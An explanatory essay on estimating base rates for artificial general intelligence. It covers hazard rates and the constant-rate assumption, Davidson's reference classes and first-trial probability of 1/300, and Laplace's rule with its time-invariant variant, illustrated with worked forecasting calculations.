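# Base rates for artificial general intelligence, and whether the rate can be assumed constant

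## What a base rate means for an event that has never happened

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have occurred, counted per case (the share of new restaurants that close within a year) or per unit of time (the number of major earthquakes in a century). Forecasters use base rates to estimate how likely an event is before they look at its details. Some have tried this for artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, defines AGI as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

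AGI has never happened, so its base rate cannot be estimated by counting past cases. The simplest alternative is to treat each year since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field, as a failed attempt, and to assume that every year had the same chance of success. The reliability of the resulting estimate depends heavily on whether that assumption is reasonable.

### An ordinary base rate, and what AGI lacks

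*Base Rates and Reference Classes* (November 2021), a set of forecasting course notes, gives three estimates of the chance that Joe Biden would be US president three years later. Presidents had completed 49 of 58 terms, which gives 84%. Leaving out the five presidents who did not last the 288 days Biden had already served raises the figure to 49 of 53, or 92%. Actuarial tables put the yearly risk of death for a man of 78 at about 5.1%, so on age alone he had roughly an 85% chance of surviving the term. The three estimates are within about eight points of each other, and each draws on many past cases.

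Even a base rate drawn from many cases is not quite a probability. Beck's essay for the forecasting site Metaculus, *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, compares two uses of the figure 5%. If 5% of a population has red hair, a person picked at random has a 5% chance of having red hair. If North Korea had tested a long-range missile in 5% of the last 50 years (Beck's numbers are arbitrary), 5% would be a sensible starting point for next year, but the true chance may be far from 5% because missile tests depend on political decisions. The same is true of a base rate for a technology.

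For AGI the count itself fails. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to Davidson's report, points out that dividing successes by years gives zero, and therefore a zero chance of AGI next year. The same sum would have given zero for every technology on the eve of its invention. (Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for this situation, avoids the zero by adding imaginary observations to the real ones.)

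There is also no agreed reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes the base rate. One presidential term is much like another, but AGI resembles ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build, inventions that transformed work and, in some respects, famous unsolved problems in mathematics. There is no reason to expect these groups to have the same success rate. Beck quotes the logician John Venn, who noticed in 1876 that any single thing has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Any base rate for AGI therefore depends on which events a forecaster judges similar enough, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

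### The rate and the cumulative probability

Forecasts about AGI give either a rate or a cumulative probability. A rate is the chance that AGI arrives in the next short period, given that it has not arrived yet, such as "a 1% chance next year, if it has not happened by then". Statisticians who study lifetimes and illnesses call this the hazard rate. A cumulative probability is the chance that AGI has arrived by some date, such as "a 50% chance by 2100".

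At a rate of 1% a year, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 0.99. The chance of getting through two years is 0.99 × 0.99, and the chance of getting through ten is 0.99^10, or about 0.904. The cumulative probability that the event has happened within ten years is therefore about 9.6%. It is less than 10% because the 1% for a later year applies only if the event hasn't already happened. The cumulative probability reaches 50% after about 69 years and 63% after a hundred. *Hazard functions*, a lecture by Breheny for a course on survival data, gives the general formula, in which the chance that the event hasn't happened yet is the product of (1 − rate) for every period so far.

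The version for continuous time takes only a few lines, and Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, sets them out. Let S(t) be the probability that the event has not happened by time t, and let f(t) be the probability density of its happening at t. The rate is the density divided by the probability of having got that far:

r(t) = f(t) / S(t)

Since S(t) shrinks at exactly the speed f(t), the rate also equals the speed at which the logarithm of S(t) falls. Adding up the rate from time 0 to time t, and starting from S(0) = 1, gives

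S(t) = exp(−sum of the rate from 0 to t)

where the sum is an integral if the rate varies smoothly. The cumulative probability is 1 − S(t). With a constant rate r the sum is simply r × t. Ten years at 1% then give 1 − exp(−0.1), or 9.5%; the small gap from 9.6% arises because one calculation compounds continuously and the other once a year. The engineering statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has a page, NIST's *Exponential*, with a handy shortcut: the time to a 50% chance is 0.693 divided by the rate. That is 69 years at 1% a year, 35 years at 2%, and 208 years at one in 300.

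Anyone who assigns AGI a constant rate above zero assumes that it will eventually arrive, so long as the process continues. Rodríguez notes that some events never happen to some people (not everyone marries), and that an event is certain to happen eventually only if the sum of its rate over time grows without limit. With a constant positive rate, however small, the sum does grow without limit. Davidson addresses this by first setting aside some probability that AGI is impossible, 10% in his central case.

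### Constant and known, constant and unknown, or changing

The constant-rate assumption is that the true rate is the same every year, whether or not anyone knows its value. People who argue about it often have different claims in mind. A rate that is constant and known has very different implications from one that is constant but unknown, and both differ from a rate that changes.

Take a rate that is constant and known. The process then has no memory. In symbols,

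P(T > s + t, given T > s) = P(T > t)

where T is the waiting time: the chance of waiting at least another t years is the same no matter how many years s have already passed. The standard example, which appears in the biostatistics notes *Survival Distributions, Hazard Functions, Cumulative Hazards*, is a light bulb that is as likely to burn out next week at one month old as at five years old. NIST adds that the exponential distribution, the one with S(t) = exp(−r × t), is the only lifetime distribution with this constant rate.

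If the true chance of achieving AGI is a constant 1% a year, the 70th year of research is no more likely to succeed than the first, given that the previous 69 failed. The average wait was 100 years in 1956, and after 70 years of failure it is still 100 years. Under this assumption, faster chips, better algorithms and all other progress since 1956 do not raise the yearly chance of success. Epoch AI notes that the effort to automate human work could be dated from ancient times, in which case a constant rate would make AGI as likely in any ancient year as it is today.

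(None of this means that a forecaster in 1956 should have bet equally on every calendar year. From that vantage point, the chance that AGI arrives in exactly the 70th year is only about 0.5%, half the figure for the first year, because there is an even chance that it would have arrived already. The rate is a statement about each year once the earlier ones have failed.)

Assuming a known constant rate also prevents a forecaster from learning from failure, which is why Davidson rejects it. He finds one in 300 a reasonable yearly chance to start with, but asks what one should think after 10,000 years of sustained, unsuccessful effort. A forecaster who treats the rate as known must still answer one in 300. If that rate were correct, the probability of failing for that long would be about three in a million billion, so the sensible conclusion is that the rate was lower all along.

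A forecaster who assumes a constant rate can lower their estimate after years without AGI only if they treat that rate as unknown. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 2% or 0.2% a year. The predicted rate, meaning the forecaster's current estimate, is the average of the two, 1.1%. Seventy years then pass without AGI. The probability of this is about 24% if the true rate is 2%, and about 87% if it is 0.2%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the true rate is 2% falls from 50% to about 22%. The predicted rate therefore drops to about 0.6%, even though the true rate has stayed the same.

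Confusing the two versions leads to wrong numbers as well as muddled arguments. Someone who treated the 1.1% as a known rate would calculate a 54% chance of AGI within the first 70 years. The forecaster with two candidate rates should get 44%, because part of the 1.1% comes from a high rate that may be wrong.

The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last a long time more. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that a constant rate can produce this effect, provided there is a probability distribution over the size of the rate, although writers often assume that the rate must fall. For example, the atoms in a sample of unidentified radioactive material do not become more stable over time, but the longer a given atom goes without decaying, the more likely it is that the material has a long half-life. Similarly, 70 years without AGI can lead a forecaster to expect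 a longer wait even if AGI is not getting harder to build.

Finally, the true rate itself may change, as it does for most things people study. According to the biostatistics notes, the risk of serious engine trouble should rise as a car ages, while the risk of death for infants in a poorly nourished region should fall over the first year of life. The notes attribute the fall to selection, since the frailest infants die first and leave a hardier group behind. A falling rate across a population is therefore weak evidence that the risk to any one member has fallen, and a falling estimate for AGI is similarly weak evidence that the true rate has fallen. The true rate could even be rising while the estimate falls, since Ord finds that the Lindy effect can also occur with increasing rates.

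Even with a long record, a forecaster can miss a change of this sort. Beck gives the example of inflation, which exceeded 5% in 15 of the 73 years before the Covid pandemic but in none of the last 30 of those years. Any base rate from 0% to 20% looked defensible, but most of the years it was based on offered little evidence about inflation during a global pandemic. Beck admits that he stuck too closely to the base rate and did not foresee the rise.

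The cumulative probability can still be calculated from the rate when the rate changes. If the rate is 0.5% a year for twenty years and 2% a year for the next twenty, the yearly rates add up to 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, so the cumulative probability after forty years is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%. A constant rate of 1.25% a year also gives 39% after forty years, but it gives 22% after twenty, compared with 9.5% for the changing rate. NIST observes that one can approximate any changing rate by joining short periods of constant rate, so the same calculation applies.

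### Why forecasters start with a constant rate anyway

Statisticians recognize the limits of constant rates. Breheny calls them "overly simplistic for many situations", and Rodríguez thinks the exponential distribution, which assumes a constant rate, is probably too simple to be useful in applications by itself. Davidson lists the constant chance among the weaknesses of his method and says that it is "of course unrealistic".

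A base rate is attractive because it requires so little information. Davidson asks the reader to imagine someone isolated since 1956 who is told each year how much research effort and computing power is going into AI, and that AGI has not arrived. The simplest version uses only the number of years that have passed and a guess at how hard the problem looked at the outset. Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, holds that nobody has enough evidence to pin down when AI will begin to transform the world. If he is right, a starting estimate that does not depend on a detailed account of AI progress is useful.

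Good forecasters already start with a base rate. Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) quotes an example from the book *Superforecasting*, in which the task is to guess whether a particular family owns a pet. Skilled forecasters begin with the share of American households that own one, about 62%, before considering the family's details. Psychologists call the first step the outside view and the second the inside view. Most people skip the outside view. In an experiment that Beck describes, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave participants personality sketches and told them that the sketches came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, or from a group with the proportions reversed. Participants relied on the sketches and largely ignored the proportions.

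Beck reports that forecasters who use base rates tend to be more accurate. But the research he cites comes from geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and base rates are much less suited to AGI than to most tournament questions. The finding therefore supports using base rates more than it supports any particular number for AGI.

A base rate gives people a definite starting point from which to argue for a higher or lower estimate. Suppose the base rate is 1% a year and someone believes that AGI has an even chance of arriving within ten years, which requires an average rate of 6.9% a year. That person needs to explain what has raised the rate to about seven times the base rate, and a critic can then examine each part of the explanation.

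Some readers doubt that the starting figure means anything. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless because there was never a clear-cut first attempt at AGI, let alone one whose chance of success bears on every later attempt. Davidson has a decent answer to the first objection. His results stay essentially the same if the years are divided into months or much finer slices, as long as the starting probability shrinks to match, so they don't depend on identifying a discrete attempt. The second objection is harder to dismiss, because the constant-rate assumption does tie the early years to the late ones. Davidson argues that a constant chance is easier to accept as a first step because his method deliberately leaves out the details of AI research, but that doesn't make the assumption true.

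A forecaster who accepts that first step has to define the event, choose comparison cases, compute a constant rate from the record of failures, and test whether the rate is constant. The forecaster then corrects for research effort, computing power, the number of steps AGI may need, and events that raise or lower the rate. Finally, the forecaster weighs the result against other forecasts and decides when a constant rate is good enough.

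## Defining the event and choosing comparison cases

To count failures, a forecaster must first define success. Davidson's definition of AGI includes a collection of narrower programs as well as a single program. Its cost condition excludes a system that matches people at everything but costs ten times their wages.

Metaculus's question on "weakly general AI" sets a much lower bar than Davidson's, a short list of tests that includes a school mathematics exam and an Atari game. Surveys that ask when AI will automate all human jobs, including physical work, set a higher one. A single occupation that is hard to automate can delay that event, whereas Davidson's "virtually any" allows exceptions.

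Forecast dates differ with the definition of the event. A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites one survey in which the median AI expert gave even odds that AI would automate all human jobs by 2116, and another in which the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave even odds of AGI by 2081. The surveys polled different people, so the definition may account for only part of the 35-year gap.

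Base-rate forecasts depend little on how AGI is defined, which Davidson lists among the weaknesses of his method. His inputs rest on judgements about vague categories such as "ambitious technology", and he doubts that those judgements would change if AGI were defined as something slightly easier or harder to achieve. Weakly general AI and AGI fit many of the same categories, so a forecaster could easily give both the same starting probability. The definition matters more for deciding whether the event has already happened.

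### Whether the record still contains no success

The calculation uses the fact that AGI has not arrived as evidence. People who agree about what current systems can do may still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because they have different ideas of what it requires, and those ideas can change as systems improve. In comments on the blog thezvi, one reader asked how much of this change is moving the goalposts and how much is people realizing they were wrong about what would be strong evidence of AGI, and another reader thought it was some of both.

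A high score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) isn't enough to show that a system meets Davidson's definition of AGI. Any benchmark covers only some of the cognitive tasks that people do, and the score doesn't show whether the system can do the rest at no greater cost than a person. A forecaster who uses his definition can reasonably keep recording failures, but one who is unsure whether current systems meet it should include that doubt in the forecast. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI is already here and, if it is not, a 4% chance that it arrives in the next decade. The cumulative probability is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.04, or 13.6%, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from doubt about whether current systems meet the definition.

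A definition of AGI that keeps changing is worse than a vague one. If forecasters tighten the definition whenever a system meets it, they will record a failure every year and their predicted rate will keep falling, even while the systems improve. Fixing the definition before looking at candidate systems avoids this problem.

There may also be no single year in which AGI arrives. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's guide raised the possibility of outcomes with only "some degree of AGI-ness". AI Impacts, a research group that studies past inventions for clues about AI, gives some support to this worry in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*. It reports that the first version of a new technology almost always has very low practical value, and that improvement after that is very quick. A forecaster can choose a threshold, such as the first working version or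 the first affordable one, and apply it to both AGI and the comparison cases. If improvement is quick, the dates of the first working version and the first affordable one may be close together.

### Davidson's four classes

Davidson needs a first-trial probability, the chance of success he would have given the first year of effort before seeing any failures. A trial is a calendar year of sustained AI research, counted from 1956. To set this probability, he draws a bound or an estimate from each of several reference classes and weighs them by how closely they resemble AGI.

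He illustrates the second step with invented numbers. If a quarter of hard computer science problems were solved within 20 years, the matching first-trial probability would be about 1/60. This conversion accounts for the fall in his predicted rate after each failure. In his preferred version, a first-trial probability of 1/N means an even chance of success within the first N − 1 years.

Davidson gives most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific or engineering (STEM) field is explicitly trying to build. His supplement *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* gives examples from several sciences. In 1930 physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force, and 15 years later they had built an atomic bomb. Mendeleev published his periodic table 82 years after Lavoisier's treatise on the elements. Steam engines took 148 years to get from the first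 commercial model to supplying 80% of American power. By Davidson's count there are 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years and a mean of 78.

He uses this record to set three values for the first-trial probability. After such successes, he argues, it would be unreasonable to give AI research less than a 3% chance of reaching one of its central aims in a century of sustained effort, so the probability should be above 1/3000. An optimist who compares AGI with the quicker examples might expect a 50% chance within 50 years, which gives 1/50. His conservative estimate is 1/300, which gives a 25% chance in the first century. This is lower than the raw average suggests, partly because AGI may be unusually ambitious and partly because it may turn out to be thousands of specialized systems that need several separate breakthroughs.

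The examples fit the class rather loosely. Davidson uses 1895 as the start date for completing the standard model of particle physics, but nobody was pursuing that goal then. He concedes that explicit goals may succeed less often than open-ended exploration. Several of his end dates also mark widespread use instead of invention. His end date for solar power is 2017, when it supplied 2.6% of the world's electricity, although the first (very inefficient) panel dates from 1881. A forecaster who wants to know when AGI will first exist should arguably use the date of invention, which would shorten some of the waits considerably.

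Davidson checks his approach against other technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020. If a serious research effort is a reason to expect AGI, it is also a reason to expect other ambitious technologies, so the same reasoning should not predict implausibly many of them. He supposes that researchers are working on ten transformative technologies and expects fewer than 0.5 successes in ten years. Over those 100 technology-years, that implies a current yearly chance of at most 1/200 for each technology. A first-trial probability of 1/100 is compatible with this if the efforts have already been failing for about a century, since his predicted rate would by then have halved. He therefore caps the first-trial probability at 1/100, or at 1/300 if one expects fewer than 0.25 successes per decade. He considers the check highly relevant in principle but has very little confidence in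 the numbers.

Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy names the Neolithic Revolution and the Industrial Revolution as two good candidates for technologies that transformed work and society. Two events in 10,000 years would be a rate of one per 5,000 years. He assumes instead that the chance of such an event in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, which gives most of the 10,000 years very little weight. In a related calculation, he equates all technological progress between 5000 BC and 1956 with 139 years of progress at the average pace since 1956. His resulting estimate is about a 1/130 chance per year of any transformative development. AGI is only one such possible development, so its chance must be lower.

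This bound is nearly forty times the plain count, entirely because it lets the rate vary over history. The bound also depends on what counts as transformative. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviews four definitions of transformative AI and judges all of them somewhat ambiguous. In a note, Open Philanthropy stresses that the term means something on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, far beyond what people usually mean by a "4th industrial revolution". *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution* uses the same threshold, which excludes even the Green Revolution in agriculture, although the essay credits it with saving over a billion people from starvation. Counting one more event of that size would raise Davidson's bound by roughly half.

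Davidson's last comparison class is notable mathematical conjectures, which he includes because AGI might need one deep insight. AI Impacts collected conjectures without explicitly selecting them for difficulty and found that an open one has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. The same data are also relevant to whether that chance stays constant. Davidson thinks this class has the best data of the four but is the least relevant, because he doubts that building AGI is much like proving a theorem.

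### How he reaches 1/300

The third column of this table converts each first-trial probability into the chance of success within a century, using Davidson's update for failures.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance within the first 100 years | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious aims of STEM fields | above 1/3000; conservative 1/300; optimistic 1/50 | above 3%; 25%; 67% | Most informative |
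| Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | below 50%, or below 25% | Weakly informative |
| Transformative technologies | below 1/130 | below 44% | Somewhat informative |
| Mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 37% | Least informative |

Davidson has no formula for combining the comparison cases. He favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, leans towards the upper end, and says he would pick about 1/300, "perhaps higher", if he had to choose one number. The top of the range matches the looser cap from the technologies of 2020. The bottom is close to the figure of about 1/950 implied by his summary for Open Philanthropy, where he requires a chance of at least 5% within the first 50 years of effort. The 1/300 figure matches the conservative estimate from STEM fields and is near the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale.

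These fractions are easier to judge as dates. Someone in 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/100 expected even odds of AGI by 2055. At 1/300 the date was 2255, and at 1/1000 it was 2955. Davidson says that one could reasonably differ from the figure for any class by at least a factor of three in either direction, and he calls all four arguments fairly weak. (Epoch AI's guide gives his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. That is actually his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 using a first-trial probability of 1/300.)

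### Other candidate classes

Davidson's reviewers proposed several more classes, though he was unsure what numbers they would produce. One was the time between conceiving of a technology and building it. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer in the 1830s and engineers built an electronic one in 1945, about 110 years later, which would suggest a first-trial probability near 1/110. Another was what the reviewers called crazy-hard ancient ambitions: immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. Only the moon flight has succeeded. If people have pursued each of the six for 2,500 years, that is one success in 15,000 years of trying. This rate is over a hundred times lower than the Babbage estimate, although most of those years involved nothing resembling modern research.

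General-purpose technologies are a more conventional choice of comparison case. *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel's description of them as unusually pervasive, likely to lead to complementary inventions, and capable of large improvements. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, in *Economic Transformations* (2005), list 24, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. That averages about one every 400 years over some 10,000 years, but the list places about seven in the twentieth century, or one every 14 years.

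The recent figure of 1/14 does little to constrain estimates of the chance of AGI. As with transformative technologies, it is the chance that any member of the class arrives, so it only sets a ceiling for AGI, and that ceiling is well above even Davidson's optimistic estimate. The list also includes lean production, which changed factories but not on the scale that people expect of AGI. Garfinkel separates out the "revolutionary" technologies that supported a fundamental change in economic production, and his two leading examples are domesticated crops and the steam engine. A forecaster who accepts that narrower class returns to using Davidson's two revolutions as comparison cases.

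The economist Robin Hanson counts changes in the growth rate of the world economy instead of inventions. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fits two million years of estimated world output with three modes of growth, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. Each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Two transitions in two million years would give a very low rate per calendar year, but each mode multiplied output by a few hundred, which is about eight doublings. If a new mode arrives once every eight doublings, and the economy grows by 3.5% a year, the average wait is about 160 years. That gives a yearly chance of 1/160 for a new mode, whatever its cause, which is not far from Davidson's 1/130.

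The agreement between the two figures is weak evidence, because both rest on essentially the same two events. Some people doubt that there were two. In the discussion under *Phase transitions and AGI*, one participant argues that European incomes were already growing in the centuries before the Industrial Revolution, and that it may be the latest part of a single accelerating trend since about 10,000 BC. Another replies that only Britain and the Netherlands had substantial growth per person before the end of the Napoleonic Wars, so the data still fit a transition, though a smooth one. If the first participant is right, there was only one transition and the estimated rate halves.

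The most carefully measured comparison cases are abrupt jumps in technological trends. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures the size of a jump in years of previous progress; computer chess jumped by a little over five years in 2007. Grace (2020) reports that a search through nearly forty trends found ten events that were each worth more than a century of previous progress on some measure. Her cases include the first transatlantic telegraph, which sharply increased the speed of sending a short message across the ocean. AI Impacts put the average at roughly one large jump per trend per thousand years. This probably overstates the rate for an ordinary trend, because the group looked for trends that might contain jumps.

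The 1/1000 rate is the chance that some measure of AI jumps far ahead of its trend in a given year. It would fall at the bottom of Davidson's range, but it is not the chance that AGI arrives that year. AGI could arrive at the end of a steady trend, and a jump could leave AI well short of AGI. Grace's account of the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of the 1850s, gives a reason not to read too much into a jump, since by many measures it took about forty years for anyone to build a larger ship. This comparison class is more useful for estimating how suddenly AGI might arrive than for estimating when.

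### Lists of successes leave out the failures

Davidson's most important class is also the one most exposed to selection bias. He picked its members because they had succeeded, and people remember successful projects better than abandoned ones. Because the average wait of 78 years covers only successes, it is weak evidence about a project that may never succeed.

Davidson responds by dividing his estimate by three, which allows for two forgotten failures per success if each ran for as long as the success did. Eleven successes that took 78 years each amount to one success per 78 years of effort. Adding two failures of the same length for each success would give 33 projects and one success per 234 years. With nine failures per success, the rate would be one per 780 years. Davidson says that ideally he would have gathered data on how often ambitious fields succeed. Without such data, nobody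 can say whether two or nine is closer to the truth.

He gives two reasons for thinking that AGI resembles the successes. First, a trial occurs only if a serious field keeps trying, and fields tend to abandon hopeless projects, so a long run of trials is a sign of promise. Second, most experts think that AGI is feasible, and the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist. Both reasons carry some weight, but persistence is an unreliable sign, since alchemists tried for centuries to make gold. A field can also keep going because of its by-products, as AI research produced plenty of useful software without reaching its original aim.

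The first-trial probability is supposed to describe what was reasonable to expect in 1956, but anyone choosing it now knows that decades of work followed without AGI. A forecaster who picks a low number for that reason, and then lowers it again for each failed year, counts the same evidence twice. Some participants at the Dartmouth workshop were very optimistic, so a low number did not look obvious at the time.

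The conjecture data largely avoid these problems because they include conjectures that remain unresolved, but Davidson considers them the least relevant. He acknowledges that there may be no class that both has good data and closely resembles AGI, and hopes that several weak arguments together will still narrow the range.

### One event, many classes

John Venn observed that anything belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Alan Hájek's *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) argues that this creates some version of the same problem for every major interpretation of probability, not only those based on frequencies. So even if 1/300 is a reasonable degree of belief, as Davidson calls it, it still depends on which facts about AGI the forecaster takes into account: that a field is trying to build it, that it would transform the economy, or that it may need a deep insight.

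Davidson chose these four classes because he could get a meaningful constraint from each, and he doesn't claim that they include the right class or are the best four. Writing for Open Philanthropy, he explained that he also wanted some classes that pointed to high probabilities and some that pointed to low ones. This protects against the most obvious abuse, which is choosing the one class that gives the answer you already wanted, but choosing and weighting the classes still takes judgement. Epoch AI notes that the choice of classes makes a very large difference to the final result.

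A better reply is that most of Davidson's numbers are bounds. A floor of 1/3000 and a ceiling of 1/130 can both be right, whereas estimates of 1/50 and 1/300 would conflict. AGI can belong to both the class of ambitious research aims and the class of transformative technologies, and one class can set the floor while the other sets the ceiling. Hájek and Jeremy Strasser also prompted Davidson to connect disagreement between classes with confidence in the first-trial probability. If the classes suggest very different levels of difficulty, the forecaster should be less confident in that probability and lower it faster after failures.

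In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, objects to calling reference-class arguments the "outside view" because people also use the term for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and distrusting claims that sound strange. These are different methods, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest. For example, the good record of base rates in forecasting tournaments does not support distrusting strange claims.

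Davidson calls his whole approach an outside view, but his four classes involve quite different kinds of reasoning. The conjecture data give a measured frequency. The transformative technologies give a frequency based on two events and an assumption about progress. The technologies of 2020 provide a consistency check, and Davidson calls the list of scientific successes an "intuition pump". He spells out each argument, so a reader can follow Kokotajlo's advice, ignore the label and reject the arguments one at a time. Dropping the conjectures changes little. Dropping the scientific successes leaves two upper bounds and an estimate from mathematics that Davidson hardly trusts, with no good reason to think the first-trial probability is above one in 10,000. The case against a very low base rate for AGI therefore rests mainly on a judgement about how often ambitious research fields achieve their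 goals.

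## Computing a constant rate from a record of failures

If AGI does not arrive before the end of 2026, a forecaster who counts calendar years from 1956 will have 70 failures and no successes. To estimate the chance of AGI in the following ten years from that record, the forecaster also has to decide how likely success was before the count began. Depending on that decision, the usual formulas give anything from under 1% to 12.5%.

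### Laplace's rule

Suppose that every trial has the same chance p of success, and that nobody knows what p is. Pierre-Simon Laplace gave every value of p between 0 and 1 the same weight at the start, so that p is as likely to lie between 0 and 0.01 as between 0.50 and 0.51. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. (A prior is the probability distribution someone holds before seeing the evidence.)

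If the true chance is p, then n failures in a row have probability (1 − p)^n. By Bayes' rule, one multiplies the starting weight of each p by that number, which cuts the high values most. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of p under the new weights:

∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The answer is the same as if someone had added one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then taken the share of successes. Before any trial it is 1/2, and after 70 failures it is 1/72.

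After n failures, the chance that the next m trials all fail is (n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1). The intermediate terms cancel, leaving (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one. According to *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell 1989), he has perhaps been ridiculed more for this than for anything else he wrote. But Laplace immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what produces days and seasons. His number was meant only for a person who knows about the past sunrises and nothing else. Likewise, any number that comes from counting years without AGI is meant only for a person who knows nothing beyond that count.

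Zabell explains that the rule can be derived without an unknown chance p. The same 1/(n + 2) follows if every total number of successes is equally likely and the order of successes and failures doesn't affect their probability, a property called exchangeability. This derivation works for a finite series of trials, and two Swiss mathematicians, Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier, had found it by 1799. It removes an old complaint about "probabilities of probabilities", but it hardly makes the assumption easier to accept for AGI, because exchangeability implies that success was as likely in 1957 as in 2026.

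### What the rule implies about 1956

Davidson applies Laplace's rule to the 64 years without AGI from 1956 to 2020, which gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year. The chance that all 16 years to 2036 pass without AGI is 65/81, or about 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%.

He then rejects the result, mainly because the same rule would have given implausibly high probabilities at the start of AGI research. A forecaster using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance (10/11) in the first ten. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The forecaster would also have given only a 1.4% chance (1/71) that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2026.

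Laplace's rule assumes that someone who knows nothing about an event should give it an even chance. Zabell calls this assumption the rule's Achilles' heel, and critics noticed the problem long before anyone worked on AI. John Maynard Keynes asked whether a person who knows no Arabic should therefore think every statement in Arabic has an even chance of being true.

The Jeffreys prior, which statisticians also use to express ignorance, has the same fault. It puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1, since many events are almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. It amounts to adding half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure to the record, so it also gives 50% for the first year, and it gives 82% for the first ten. But its estimates fall faster after failures. Davidson's estimate for 2036, as seen from 2020, is 11% with the Jeffreys prior and 20% with the uniform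 one, so even after 64 years of evidence, the choice between two reasonable priors changes the estimate by nearly a factor of two.

The result of Laplace's rule also depends on how long a trial is. The 91% probability for the first ten years assumes that each year is one trial. With the same assumptions about AI research, two-year trials give 83% and one-month trials give 99%.

The choice of trial length matters less when the record is long. At the end of 2026, the rule gives a chance of AGI within ten years of 12.5% with monthly trials, 12.3% with yearly trials and 11.1% with ten-year trials. The choice would matter much more for a technology that researchers have pursued for only five years.

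### Removing the length of a trial

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, describe two seismologists who have watched a region for a decade without an earthquake. The first counts the decade as a single trial and gets a chance of 2/3 that the next decade will be quiet too. The second counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 50%. The seismologists disagree because, without noticing, they started with different opinions. Before any observations, the first gave a quiet decade a chance of 1/2 and the second gave it 1/11.

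Their repair is to stop counting trials. They assume that events happen at some constant rate λ per unit of time, and ask for a prior over λ that does not change when someone measures time in days instead of years. Apart from a constant factor, only one density has this property, and it is proportional to 1/λ. It gives the same weight to every doubling of the rate, so that a rate between 0.1% and 0.2% a year is as likely as one between 1% and 2%. If there have been S events in T years, this scale-invariant prior leads to a simple formula:

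P(no event in the next t years) = (1 + t/T)^(−S)

For AGI, S is zero, and anything to the power of zero is 1. The formula would make it certain that AGI will not arrive in the next t years, for any t. The scale-invariant prior puts so much weight on rates close to zero that a record without a single success cannot pull the estimate away from them. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one imaginary success, which gives the version to use for AGI:

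P(no success in the next t years) = 1/(1 + t/T)

They reach the same formula by letting the trials in Laplace's rule become infinitely short, and also from a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that favours shorter computer programs as explanations of the data. With T = 70 and t = 10, the chance of no AGI is 1/(1 + 10/70) = 0.875, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 12.5%.

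The imaginary success affects the result considerably, because it turns the 1/λ prior into a flat one, which gives equal weight to every rate from zero upwards. A flat prior stays flat when the unit of time changes, so the answer still does not depend on the choice of unit. But the imaginary success also makes low rates artificially unlikely, as the two researchers acknowledge.

As a result, the time-invariant rule's forecasts in the early years are as optimistic as those from Laplace's rule. After one year of AI research, it would have given a 91% chance of AGI within the next ten. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when the record is much shorter than the forecast period, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait. A 70-year record is long enough for a ten-year forecast, but Davidson's comparison cases give some reason to expect AGI to take a long time. Sevilla and Erdil consider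 an approach like Davidson's better for such cases.

The choice of prior would matter less if AGI had happened before. A 2022 forecast of whether Chile would have another earthquake of magnitude 8 or more before 2030 shows why. Using the last three such earthquakes, the scale-invariant prior gives a 62% chance, while Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76%. Using all 14 since 1906, the scale-invariant prior gives 56%, and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives about 60%. With 14 events, the data largely determine the answer.

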